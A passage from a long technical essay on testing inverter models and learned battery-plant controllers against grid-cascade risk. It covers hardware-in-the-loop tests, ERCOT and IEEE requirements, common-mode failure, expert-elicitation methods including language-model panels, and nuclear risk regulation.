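- With r = 1.2, the error grows to 1.2 volts, then 1.44, and exceeds 6 volts after ten round trips.

A weak grid, with few lines or few large generators nearby, has a high impedance and so a high r. Cascades weaken the grid by removing lines, so the test is most likely to become unstable in the conditions that matter most. Engineers can filter the returning current to keep the loop stable, but the filter may remove a fast oscillation that they wanted to find.

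How much these errors matter depends on the test. In *Hardware-Based Microgrid Coupled to Real-Time Simulated Power Grids* (2024), delay did not significantly affect the results, but signal distortion could visibly change them. The amplifier's speed also matters in deep voltage dips. If the amplifier needs 2 milliseconds to bring the voltage down to 0.40, the controller receives a gradual drop instead of a sudden one, and the test may not reveal a fault in the controller's response to sudden drops.

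### A solar inverter that tripped when its model did not

NREL tested a 2 MVA solar inverter in 2025 with a manufacturer and a Florida utility. Shah, Koralewicz and colleagues compared the inverter with the vendor's black-box EMT model in *EMT Model Validation of a 2 MVA PV Inverter* (2025).

DC power supplies imitated solar panels on one side of the inverter, and a 7 MVA grid simulator applied disturbances through a transformer on the other. The disturbances were fixed, and no simulated network responded to the inverter, so the test was simpler than the closed loop described above. The voltage dips reduced the voltage by 10% to 60% for 50 or 200 milliseconds.

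| Test | Real inverter | Vendor's model at first |
|---|---|---|
| 30% dip for 200 ms | Stayed connected | Matched closely |
| 60% dip for 50 ms | Tripped at the end of the dip | Matched during the dip, then kept running |
| Phase jump of 30 degrees | Produced temporary distortion | Matched the average power but not the distortion |
| Frequency scan | Resonance at 5–6 Hz | No resonance |

In a frequency scan, engineers add a small ripple to the voltage at one frequency at a time and measure how strongly the inverter's current responds. A resonance is a frequency at which the response is unusually strong, and on a weak grid it can grow into an oscillation. The scan isolates errors at single frequencies, which Shah and colleagues explain are easy to miss in a voltage dip because the dip excites many frequencies at once.

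The scan also helped find the cause. The model's errors lay between 1 and 10 Hz, in the part of the response that depends on how the inverter controls real power. At low frequencies, that control is closely tied to the DC side, so the team compared the DC voltages during the 60% dip. The real inverter's DC voltage had risen too high and triggered the trip, while the model's had not. An inverter can't export as much power during a dip, so the power still arriving from the DC supply raises the DC voltage.

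The fault was in the model of the laboratory's DC supply, which had the wrong relationship between voltage and current. When the engineers matched it to the real supply's settings, the simulation reproduced both the trip and the resonance. It reproduced the distortion after the phase jump once they added magnetic saturation, a limit on the flux the core can carry, to the transformer model.

This correction is better evidence than the tuning of a blackout model because it came from the power supply's settings rather than being chosen to produce a trip. It also removed two separate mismatches at once. But Shah and colleagues show the improvement on the same disturbances that had revealed the errors, and a dip they had not used in the diagnosis would have been a stronger test.

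The 60% dip left 0.40 of normal voltage, as in the battery example, but lasted only a third as long. If the engineers had tested only the 30% dip, they would have concluded that the model was accurate. An exact copy of the controller would not have prevented the error, because the mistake was in the model of the equipment around it. A controller hardware-in-the-loop test with the same wrong DC model would probably have missed the trip too, since the simulator would have supplied the DC voltage. The trip also depended on the laboratory's power supply, so a battery inverter needs a test with a real battery or a carefully matched substitute.

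Shah and colleagues describe no learned component in their inverter. A frequency scan of a neural network is useful but limited, because it makes only small changes around one operating point. In the earlier two-network example, the added term is zero at voltages of 0.90 or more, so a scan that varies the voltage by 0.01 around 1.00 would give the same result for every value of the weight c.

### The tests that ERCOT requires

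ERCOT requires evidence that the EMT model of an inverter matches the real inverter. ERCOT's *DWG Procedure Manual* (2026) asks for five kinds of test on both:

- a 3% step in voltage, up and down
- low- and high-voltage ride-through, including a series of separate dips
- operation on progressively weaker grids, with a short fault before each change
- phase jumps, for example starting at 180 degrees and shrinking by 30 degrees until the inverter stays connected
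- a frequency scan from 5 to 55 Hz in steps of 1 Hz, for one strong grid and two weak ones

Batteries must go through the tests while charging and while discharging. ERCOT considers this work consistent with the factory tests described in NERC's MOD-026-2. The manual also requires owners to submit a new model within 30 days of a change that affects the plant's dynamic performance, whereas MOD-026-2 allows 180 days.

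A frequency scan like the one ERCOT describes might only just have caught the resonance in the NREL inverter. Shah and colleagues measured frequencies relative to the grid's 60 Hz wave, so their 5–6 Hz corresponds to about 54–55 Hz in the scan, the last two steps of its range. A resonance at 4 Hz on their scale would appear at 56 Hz, outside the range.

An inverter can also meet the ride-through criteria in ERCOT's manual while contributing to a cascade. The manual requires a plant's model to supply real current when voltage dips to no less than 0.50 of normal, and to return to full power within one second after the voltage recovers. In a dip to 0.40, all 31 battery plants could therefore stop delivering power, take up to a second to resume, and still pass. During that second the grid could be short by up to 1,550 MW, more than the 1,200 MW loss it can absorb.

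The hardware tests need not be site-specific, and the laboratory uses an inverter with typical default settings. ERCOT's *RIW Review of PGRR 085r2* (2021) confirms that several projects can submit the same report if they use the same inverter. Sharing a report avoids repeat tests when the software is identical, but if one battery plant's trip threshold differs from the default, the report does not show when that plant will trip.

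### Testing under IEEE 2800

IEEE 2800-2022 requires manufacturers to test individual units, according to ESIG's *Discussion on Validation* (2025). A companion document, IEEE 2800.2-2026, sets out how to check that a whole plant conforms. IEEE (2026) approved it in February and published it on 30 June. The process begins with type tests, which are laboratory tests of one unit. Engineers use the results to validate a model of the unit, then build a plant model from it and simulate the plant against the standard's requirements. Once the plant is built, they check it and compare its model with measurements made during commissioning and later operation.

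IEEE's *P2800.2 WG Mtg 2023 08 29 30 31 Draft Minutes* (2024), from the working group that drafted the document, include the view that any device whose behaviour is defined by software definitely needs some kind of unit-level test to validate its model. A neural-network controller clearly fits that description. But at an earlier meeting, according to IEEE's *P2800.2 WG Mtg 2022 12 06 07 08 Draft Minutes* (2023), members clarified that they did not intend manufacturers to repeat the type test whenever control parameters change.

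That intention is reasonable for a conventional controller, where an engineer can often work out what a changed setting will do, but less so for a neural network, whose response at 0.40 can change with every retraining. The published document may differ from the minutes on this. Either way, a grid operator could require a new type test after each retraining.

According to another comment in the 2022 minutes, a type test has no pass or fail result, because most requirements in IEEE 2800 apply to the plant as a whole. The test is meant to show whether the unit's model is accurate. A type test of the inverter at NREL could therefore be useful even if the inverter tripped, as long as the model reproduced the trip.

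### Hardware tests of learned controllers

Published hardware tests of learned inverter controllers are small in scale and use mild conditions. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters*, used reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a neural network to keep a stand-alone inverter's voltage steady. The network had 13,442 parameters, which made it slow on the chips that usually run inverters. They then trained smaller networks to imitate it, and estimated that one with 487 parameters would take 1.1 microseconds per decision instead of 33.

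They then ran the smaller networks on a laboratory inverter of a few kilowatts and suddenly cut its load resistance from 200 to 50 ohms and from 100 to 50 ohms. Distortion in the current was 3.2–3.4%, compared with 5.3–5.4% for a standard controller. However, the steady error in the voltage was larger with the networks, at 0.39–0.48% compared with 0.18–0.19%.

The inverter was not connected to a grid and supplied the voltage itself, so the test could not include a voltage dip from outside. The compressed network that the plant will run learned to match the large one only on its training data, so a test at 0.40 should use the compressed network.

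Graf, Moffat and colleagues (2025), in *Grid-Connected, Data-Driven Inverter Control, Theory to Hardware*, tested a controller that learns from data without a neural network. They applied random commands to an inverter, recorded its response, and fitted a linear formula that predicts its output a few steps ahead. The controller uses the formula to choose a command 100 times a second. On a bench with two 3 kVA converters, the controller followed a step in requested power from zero to 0.3 of the inverter's rating. When the researchers limited the current to 0.2, the controller kept to the limit and delivered less power.

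Graf and colleagues then connected a 25 kVA inverter to Munich's public grid and raised the requested power in one step from zero to 80% of the inverter's rating. The controller reached the new level without overshooting. They believed this was the first real-world demonstration of data-driven control of a grid-connected inverter, and left faults to future work.

| | Yang, Cui and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
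|---|---|---|
| Controller | Neural network trained by reinforcement learning | Linear formula fitted to recorded responses |
| Equipment | Stand-alone inverter of a few kilowatts | 3 kVA on a bench, 25 kVA on a public grid |
| Disturbance | Sudden change in load | Sudden change in requested power |
| Voltage dip or fault | None | None |

Neither experiment reached an extreme state. Both changed something the controller was designed to handle, and the larger inverter had about 1/2,000 of the power of one battery plant. Vendors may have tested learned controllers in deep dips without publishing the results, but these two studies don't show how such a controller behaves at 0.40.

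### Counting tests without a failure

Suppose a laboratory tests the battery controller in n independent dips and it never trips. The calculation used earlier for recorded dips then gives a 95% upper bound on the probability p of a trip:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Tests without a trip | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For large n the bound is close to 3/n, so running ten times as many tests makes it about ten times smaller. At one test a minute, 300 tests take five hours and 3,000 take 50 hours.

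This bound does not apply when the tests repeat one scenario. A deterministic controller always gives the same output for the same inputs and memory, so it will respond to the 300th identical dip as it did to the first. If it has a fault at 0.43, 300 dips to 0.40 will never reveal it. For the software, those 300 tests count as one, and the bound remains 95%.

Repeating a test still has some value because hardware behaves slightly differently each time. Components warm up, and sensor readings contain noise. If the controller acts every 10 milliseconds, a dip may also begin just before or just after one of its readings. Laboratories can start each dip at a random moment to give the network slightly different inputs every time.

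As with simulated cases, the bound holds only if the tests are random draws from the dips that will occur in service. If the laboratory draws 300 dips from a circuit model of short circuits along the line, the 1% bound applies only to the dips in that model and to the software version tested.

### When identical controllers fail together

Suppose the tests have shown that each battery plant has at most a 1% chance of tripping in a deep dip. The cascade starts if 25 plants trip, and 31 of them receive voltages outside the records. If the plants failed independently, the probability of exactly 25 failures would be

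C(31, 25) × 0.01²⁵ × 0.99⁶ ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁴⁵

where C(31, 25) = 736,281 is the number of ways to choose the 25 plants. More than 25 failures are so much less likely that including them does not change the rounded result. A chance of 7 in 10⁴⁵ would be negligible for any purpose.

But all the plants run the same network. If a dip that trips one plant trips them all, the probability of a cascade is the 1% for a single plant. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many units fail together from a shared cause. If only one trip in ten came from a shared fault, the chance of losing all 31 plants would still be 0.1%, about 10⁴¹ times the figure for independent failures.

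The data centres in Virginia are a field example with conventional equipment, since many of their backup systems used the same rule for counting dips. Each system could have had an excellent record on its own without making the group any safer.

A 1% bound on failure from testing one inverter is therefore also roughly the bound on losing all forty plants together, so having more plants does not make it safer. Testing 31 identical inverters in the same dip would not tighten the bound. It would only help find differences in hardware, such as worn capacitors or a wrong setting, which are less likely to affect most plants at once.

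On the other hand, because the units run identical software, testing one reveals a lot about the others. Suppose the simulation gives the voltage at each of 31 plants, and the real controller would trip at 25 of them. The laboratory picks five of the 31 plants at random and tests one inverter at each of those plants' simulated voltages. It would miss the problem only if all five came from the six plants that stay connected, which has a probability of 6/169,911, or about one in 28,000. Five tests without a trip could therefore almost rule out a cascade from a mass trip in that scenario, if the simulated voltages are right and the tested inverter matches those in the field.

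The five tests do not cover other scenarios, and most of the remaining danger comes from inputs that all the plants share. The depth of the dip varies from plant to plant, so a fault confined to voltages between 0.43 and 0.44 would trip only a few. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere, so a fault confined to frequencies between 59.70 and 59.71 Hz could trip every plant at once, and a laboratory that always tests at exactly 60 Hz would miss it. The battery's state of charge, instructions from the grid operator and the date on the controller's clock could have the same effect. Laboratories should therefore vary the shared inputs as carefully as the voltage.

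Using two vendors reduces the danger only if their controllers really differ. If twenty plants used one network and twenty used another, a fault that tripped one group would disconnect 1,000 MW, which the grid can absorb. But if both vendors trained their networks on dips from the same scenario generator, the two networks could mishandle the same kinds of dip.

### The simulated grid around the hardware

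A hardware-in-the-loop test feeds a simulated voltage to real equipment. ESIG lists a validated model of the system among the requirements for such a test, and suggests checking the model against field measurements or another simulation tool. No field measurements exist for a region-wide dip to 0.40, and another simulator may share the same errors. If the simulated voltage at a plant is 0.40 but the true voltage would be 0.33, the test does not show how the equipment would respond to the true dip.

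The laboratory can reduce this problem by testing a range of voltages around each predicted one, for instance every 0.02 from 0.30 to 0.50. These results show how the inverter responds to a given voltage, so they remain useful if someone later corrects the grid model. The modeller can also add them to the evidence for the input-coverage check, which previously stopped at 0.80.

The interaction between the plants and the grid is harder to test. Many laboratory tests, including the hardware tests in ERCOT's manual, connect the inverter to a controllable voltage source. The source returns to normal voltage on schedule whatever the inverter does, so the test cannot produce a cascade. A closed loop with a simulated network can produce one, but the simulator must solve every step in real time, which limits the size of the network. Laboratories may therefore model only the area around the plant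 in detail and replace the rest of the grid with a simple source. If that source holds the frequency steady when 1,550 MW disappears, the test will make the grid look stronger than it is.

Engineers can repeat the closed-loop test with several versions of the simulated grid, such as one with fewer lines, one where voltage recovers more slowly and one where demand responds differently to low voltage. If the inverter stays connected in all of them, the result depends less on any one grid model. If it trips in some, engineers learn which assumptions about the grid matter, but they have no data to show which version is closest to the real grid.

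## Asking experts for probabilities

A hardware test can show how an inverter responds to a given voltage, but not how long a control room takes to react when several regions lose power at once. For unknowns like this, the modeller can ask people with relevant experience to give probabilities for the possible answers. Structured expert judgement does this with a fixed protocol that includes scoring the experts on questions with known answers.

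### What to ask and what to test

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, advise analysts to collect the available data and earlier studies first, and to ask experts only about the gaps. In the battery example, this rules out asking experts whether the fallback logic takes over from the neural network at 0.40, because the vendor can look that up and a laboratory can apply the dip to a real inverter. Experts can still help with what varies between sites, such as wrong settings like those investigators found at Odessa.

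| Unknown | What to read or test | What to ask experts |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the fallback logic engages | Vendor's documents, encrypted model, a dip on the test bench | The share of plants whose settings differ from the documents |
| How operators react | Drills on a training simulator | Minutes to the first effective instruction when alarms flood in and telephones fail |
| How long backup power lasts | Cutting the supply to a sample of phone masts | How far heavy call traffic and blocked roads would shorten it |
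| How often a deep dip meets full discharge | Fault records and the circuit formula | The share of deep dips that would fall on hot evenings |

Experts have to estimate the difference between a test and the real event. For example, operators in a drill know that something is about to go wrong, and a communications mast tested on an ordinary afternoon carries ordinary traffic.

The questions should ask for continuous quantities, such as minutes or hours, because the standard scoring method handles small counts badly. Hanea and Nane give the example of ten coral reefs. An expert who expects one to become diseased can only give zero as a low estimate, which implies a one-in-twenty chance of a negative number. Asking how many of the forty battery plants would trip has the same problem. Because the plants share their software, the answer may also well be none or nearly all, and a best estimate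 with a range describes that poorly.

### Cooke's classical model

The best-known scoring method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and two co-authors proposed in 1988. An expert gives the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each question. An expert who answers 2, 5 and 12 hours for the life of a mast's battery thinks there is a 5% chance that it lasts less than 2 hours, a 50% chance that it lasts less than 5, and a 5% chance that it lasts more than 12.

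Some of the questions are seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts do not. In a cascade study, one might ask how many minutes passed before operators cut demand in a particular past disturbance. The three quantiles divide the possible answers into four intervals, and the analyst counts how many true answers fall into each. For a well-calibrated expert, the probabilities are p = 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. If s is the vector of observed shares and M is the number of seed questions, the analyst computes

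T = 2M × Σ sₖ × ln(sₖ / pₖ)

where an empty interval adds zero. T is zero when the shares match p exactly, and it grows as they move apart.

The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. Analysts calculate it using the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. The four intervals contain 1, 4, 5 and 0 of the true answers for expert A, and 4, 2, 1 and 3 for expert B.

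| Interval | p | A: share s | A: s × ln(s/p) | B: share s | B: s × ln(s/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0693 | 0.4 | 0.8318 |
| 5% to 50% | 0.45 | 0.4 | −0.0471 | 0.2 | −0.1622 |
| 50% to 95% | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.0527 | 0.1 | −0.1504 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.05 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5375 |
| Sum | | | 0.0749 | | 1.0567 |

Multiplying each sum by 2M = 20 gives T = 1.50 for A and 21.1 for B. The calibration scores are about 0.68 for A and 0.0001 for B. Seven of the ten true answers fell outside B's 90% ranges. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of falling outside, seven or more would do so in about one of every 110,000 sets of ten questions, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

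Small differences between scores mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same outer values on ten seed questions and differed in only four of their middle values. One scored 0.83, the highest possible with ten seeds, and the other scored 0.39. Hanea and Nane regard both experts as well calibrated. They also show that T does not follow the chi-square curve closely when there are only ten seeds. They recommend using the score to separate acceptable experts from poor ones, often with a threshold of 0.05.

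An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. The information score for one question is

I = Σ pₖ × ln(pₖ / gₖ)

where gₖ is the share of the question's whole range that interval k takes up. The whole range usually runs from the lowest to the highest value that anyone gave, including the true answer if the question is a seed, plus 10% at each end. For a percentage it can simply be 0 to 100.

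Suppose the question is what percentage of a region's phone masts would still work six hours into a blackout. Answers of 30, 50 and 70 make the four shares of the range 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30, so

I = 0.10 × ln(0.05/0.30) + 0.90 × ln(0.45/0.20) = −0.18 + 0.73 = 0.55

Answers of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. The analyst averages these scores over the seed questions.

### From scores to one answer

An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, and it is zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off α. If expert B gave much narrower ranges than expert A, B's average information score might be 1.15 and A's 0.55. Multiplying these by the experts' calibration scores gives 0.374 for A and about 0.0001 for B, so B gets about 0.03% of the weight even with no cut-off.

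To choose α, the analyst tries each expert's calibration score as the cut-off, scores each resulting pool on the seeds as if it were an expert, and keeps the pool with the highest product of calibration and information. The chosen pool often relies on very few experts. *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients* reports a study in which nine participants estimated patients' risk of death. Only two, both surgical residents, scored above 0.05, and they received 93% of the weight. Their estimates lowered the range of pooled risks from 21–63% to 12–51%.

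The pool is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging their quantiles instead is quicker but can give a dangerous answer. Suppose one expert's 90% range for how long the phone masts' batteries will last is 1 to 2 hours and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5.5 to 6.5 hours, which neither expert believes. If repair crews need the phones for four hours, this range suggests that the batteries will last long enough. Averaging the distributions with equal weights gives nearly a 50% chance that they run out within four hours. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) call averaging quantiles "a very common and rather severe mistake" in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*.

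### The SSHAC procedure

Nuclear regulators use a procedure that relies on structured argument and does not score the experts. In 1997 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published recommendations from its Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) on how earthquake studies should use expert judgement. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) is the current guidance.

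The procedure gives people separate roles. Resource experts supply data. Proponents argue for a particular model, such as a formula for how shaking fades with distance from an earthquake. Integrators must set aside their own preferences, question the proponents, and build a probability distribution that covers the full range of technically defensible views. One person may play several roles but must always make clear which one applies.

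The four levels differ in how much interaction they require:

1. A small team of integrators works from the literature and its own experience.
2. The team also contacts proponents and resource experts, usually one at a time.
3. The team brings them together in workshops, where they challenge each other, while peer reviewers follow the whole study.
4. Several evaluators, or teams of evaluators, each build a complete distribution, and a facilitator combines them.

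Swiss nuclear plant owners used the fourth level in the early 2000s for PEGASOS, a study of earthquake hazard at their sites. The experts' models of ground shaking and local soil differed so much that the hazard estimates covered a wide range, and the owners later paid for a second project to narrow it. The experts still disagreed after long discussion, but the procedure does not require agreement, since integrators are supposed to preserve real disagreement.

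The roles would suit a study of the battery plants, where the vendor's engineers know the controller best but have a commercial interest in it. They could act as proponents, with independent engineers as integrators. The procedure's weakness is that it does not test whether the integrators' ranges contain the truth as often as the integrators claim. A study could use the workshops and then have each participant answer seed questions in private.

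### Whether weighting helps on new questions

A weighted pool should do well on the seed questions, because they set its weights. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. On the seeds that had set the weights, the weighted pool beat the equal-weight pool in all but one study. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that earlier comparisons of this kind tested the pools on the same seeds that set the weights, and judged them by the product of calibration and information, which is the classical model's own formula.

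Cross-validation addresses the objection that the same seed questions are used to set the weights and to test them. Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of a study's seed questions, scored the weighted and equal-weight pools on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. The weighted pool scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. The ratio of its score to the equal-weight pool's ranged from 0.44 to 7.5 across studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and the weighted pool scored higher in 42.

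The weighted pool did better overall because its ranges were narrower. The equal-weight pool was better calibrated, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43, where a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, a World Health Organization study, shows the same trade-off. Equal weights were slightly better calibrated, but weighted pools were more informative and had the higher combined score in 62% of cases.

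Other researchers have been less convinced. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights without it and predicted its answer. The weighted pool did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same test and found a significant advantage across 28 studies but no significant advantage across 40.

Cooke replied that removing one seed at a time is biased against weighting. Suppose one expert gives heads a probability of 0.8, another gives it 0.2, and a coin lands heads five times and tails five times. This record is equally likely under both experts' probabilities, so they get equal weight and the pool gives heads 0.5. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining nine tosses are four times as likely under the first expert's probabilities, so that expert gets 80% of the weight. The pool then gives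 the removed tail a probability of only 0.32. Repeating this for all ten tosses makes the pool's likelihood about a hundredth of what it is with equal weights. The bias is real, but this example exaggerates it because both experts are badly wrong about the coin.

Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both of the large reviews, so outside tests are especially important. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated panels of eight experts and scored their pooled judgements on 40 new questions with a measure unrelated to Cooke's formula. With the usual optimised cut-off, the error ranged from 6% lower than with equal weights to 1% higher. With Cooke's weights but no cut-off, it was 13–19% lower. Colson and Cooke had found that optimising the cut-off helped a great deal on the original seeds, but in Calleo's simulations, choosing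 the pool that looked best on a few seeds mostly fitted the noise in them. Because the experts were simulated, this is evidence about how the method works, not about how well it does with real panels.

Asking experts about their uncertainty in the first place has firmer support. Cooke and colleagues compared predictions with 570 true answers. A simple average of the experts' best guesses had a typical error 1.46 times that of an equal-weight pool of their probability distributions and 1.65 times that of a weighted pool. The equal-weight pool's typical error was therefore only about 1.13 times that of the weighted pool.

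For the battery decision, a range that is too narrow is worse than one that is too wide, because it could hide the risk of a cascade. This favours equal weights as the default. The modeller should also compute the weighted pool and, if the two pools lead to different decisions, report that the experts' evidence does not settle which is right.

### Language models as experts

Panels of specialists are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried replacing them with language models. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had a model give estimates as five invented personas, such as a malware specialist or a compliance officer. In some experiments the personas also saw an anonymous summary of the panel's answers and revised their own. The study mainly used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

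The panels were tested on questions with known answers about how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. Their average estimates correlated strongly with the true values (0.91–0.98), but their ranges contained the true value in only 39–80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz say that these ranges should not be read as calibrated confidence intervals.

They also repeated a study in which ice-sheet specialists had answered under Cooke's protocol. For 2050 under strong warming, both models' middle estimates of sea-level rise from the ice sheets were about 65 mm, roughly half the specialists' 120 mm. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. The panels agreed best near known baselines and diverged as they extrapolated, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to ask about a cascade that has never happened.

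Using several personas on one language model also adds less variety than it seems to. In a study of ransomware risk, personas on the same model differed by 0.5 percentage points per task after seeing the summary, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.4 points. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five.

Researchers have begun to test language models with seed questions too. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), equal averaging is competitive when every model is strong, and Cooke's weights help when some are unreliable. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) recommends collecting at least 15 questions with known answers for each model and subject. Language models look most useful for rehearsing a study. When one set of estimates looked wrong, Lorenz and Fritz read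 the written reasons and found that the question was ambiguous. "How long does backup power last?" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to the average mast or the last one working.

### Seed questions from nearby

Nobody has observed the battery controllers, or any learned controller on a transmission grid, during a regional collapse, so the seed questions must come from related cases, such as conventional plants, milder dips or other regions. An expert who answers those questions well may still judge a collapse badly, just as a neural network that performs well at familiar voltages may fail outside the range where it was tested.

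Specialists in the method accept much of this. Hanea and Nane rate seed questions by whether they come from the same subject as the real question and whether they concern the future or the past. They call past facts from an adjacent subject a "last resort", and say that researchers do not yet know how well experts extrapolate to adjacent subjects. Experts also do badly on ordinary seed questions. In the 45 published studies that Calleo reanalysed, 75% of the 453 experts had calibration scores below 0.05.

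The best defence of seed questions is that they test whether experts know how wide a range to give, a skill partly separate from knowledge of the subject. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel. The shuffled panels could not reproduce the differences in performance between the real experts, so some people seem to be consistently better at this. Modellers who don't ask experts still rely on judgement. A simulation in which operators react after ten minutes contains someone's guess, given without a range and never scored.

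I find this reply convincing for operators' reactions and backup power, where the experts have seen milder versions of both, but it fails for the network's command at 0.40. The shuffling test shows consistency within one panel's field, and being good at judging their own uncertainty doesn't help experts know how a particular set of weights extrapolates.

### Checks that limit the damage

The most useful check is to have the experts predict results that are about to arrive. Before a laboratory tests an inverter, the modeller can ask them how many milliseconds it will take to return to full power after dips to 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50. Hanea and Nane consider predictions like these, made in the subject being studied, the most desirable kind of seed question. If the experts' 90% ranges contain nine of ten results at 0.70 but only four of ten at 0.50, their judgement is getting worse as the dips move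 further from their experience. The modeller should then widen their ranges for the regional collapse, or stop relying on them.

The seeds should also come from many different events. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seeds, and *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Clemen's view that the method probably needs more than ten. But if they all concern one unusual storm, most of the answers can fall outside a good expert's ranges at once. Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 related seeds in three published studies carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In his model, if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of seeds carries more information than about 15 independent ones.

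Experts should not have to state very small probabilities directly. Ten seed questions test only the 5%, 50% and 95% values, and even a hundred would provide almost no evidence about whether an expert's "one in 1,000" is right. The modeller can instead ask for quantities that experts meet more often, such as the share of deep dips that happen on hot evenings, and use them to calculate the probability of the rare combination. This works only if the questions allow for dependence, as in the earlier example of deep dips during full discharge.

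Finally, the modeller should publish each expert's answers and reasons beside the pooled result. If one expert gives operators a 5% chance of missing a ten-minute deadline and another gives them 60%, the equal-weight average is about 33%, which neither expert believes. Readers may learn from the reasons that one expert assumed working telephones and the other did not. Testing the control room's backup telephones would then be more useful than adding experts to the panel.

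## How other regulators treat predictions they cannot test

Regulators outside the electricity industry have acted on untested predictions for decades. Nuclear regulators do not melt a reactor core to check a safety analysis, and the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. Vehicle authorities and bank supervisors face a milder form of the problem, because crashes and financial crises do happen, but rarely in the form that a new system or a changed market will produce.

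### Nuclear power

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) lists the ways an accident could unfold at a reactor, multiplies the probabilities along each path, and adds up the results. Its main output is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that would seriously damage the fuel. A plant owner who wants to change something the licence depends on, such as how often to test a backup pump, may support the request with this calculation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Use of PRA in Plant-Specific Reactor Regulatory Activities* (1998) announced the first guide to doing so, Regulatory Guide 1.174. The guide, titled *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions*, is now at Revision 3.

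The owner must show that the change:

- meets the existing regulations
- keeps defence in depth, meaning several independent barriers between the fuel and the public
- keeps enough safety margin between expected conditions and the point of failure
- raises the computed risk by only a small amount
- comes with monitoring that would reveal a mistake

The NRC sets numerical thresholds only for the increase in risk. If a change adds less than one in a million per year to the core damage frequency, the NRC normally treats the increase as very small. It considers an increase of between one and ten in a million per year if the plant's total core damage frequency is below 100 in a million per year, and it normally rejects anything larger. A change that meets these thresholds can still fail on defence in depth or safety margin.

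The other requirements matter because the computed number can be badly wrong. Suppose a plant needs emergency cooling once in ten years and has two identical pumps, each with a 0.003 chance of failing to start. The owner wants to retire a third pump of a different design that would have covered nearly every double failure. If the two remaining pumps fail independently, the added risk is

0.1 × 0.003 × 0.003 = 0.9 in a million per year

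which counts as very small. If 5% of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, the added risk is about 16 in a million, and the NRC would normally refuse. The owner might have no data to distinguish the two cases, since plants rarely need both pumps at once. Defence in depth gives the NRC a reason to question the change whichever number is right.

The NRC is stricter about shared software. An owner who installs digital safety controls must consider a fault that disables every copy at once, and show either that the plant would withstand it or that a different kind of equipment could take over. Since 2023 the NRC has also accepted arguments based on risk calculations.

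*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) separates three kinds of uncertainty about the calculation and explains how to handle each. Parameter uncertainty concerns numbers such as the 0.003, and the owner expresses it as a probability distribution. Model uncertainty arises when experts disagree about how something works, so the owner repeats the calculation under reasonable alternative assumptions and reports any that would change the decision. Completeness uncertainty concerns whatever the calculation leaves out. Nobody can calculate the effect of omissions that no one has thought of, but for known omissions a pessimistic estimate may be enough, or the owner can narrow the request so that it does not depend on the missing part.

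NRC staff review each request, usually after independent engineers have checked the risk assessment against an industry standard. If the evidence is weak, the staff can ask for more analysis, accept the change with extra precautions, or reject it.

The NRC's system for judging risk failed at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. In late 2001 the NRC wanted the reactor to shut down by the end of the year so that workers could look for cracked nozzles in the lid of its pressure vessel. The owner asked for more time. NRC staff applied the principles of Regulatory Guide 1.174, judged the added risk acceptable, and let the plant run until mid-February. In March, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid, leaving a thin stainless-steel lining to hold the reactor's pressure. The risk estimate was incomplete because it covered cracked nozzles but not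 corrosion on this scale. Even with that gap in the estimate, an inspection by the end of 2001 would have found the cavity sooner.

One weakness of defence in depth is that people can interpret it differently. Some owners had relied on the pressure in the containment building during an accident to keep the emergency pumps working. If the building leaked, the pumps could fail too, so two supposedly independent barriers would depend on each other. According to the NRC, the Commission reviewed this practice and then ordered its staff to use precise language in the guide so that everyone would interpret defence in depth consistently. Revision 3 contains the added guidance.

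### Nuclear weapons without explosive tests

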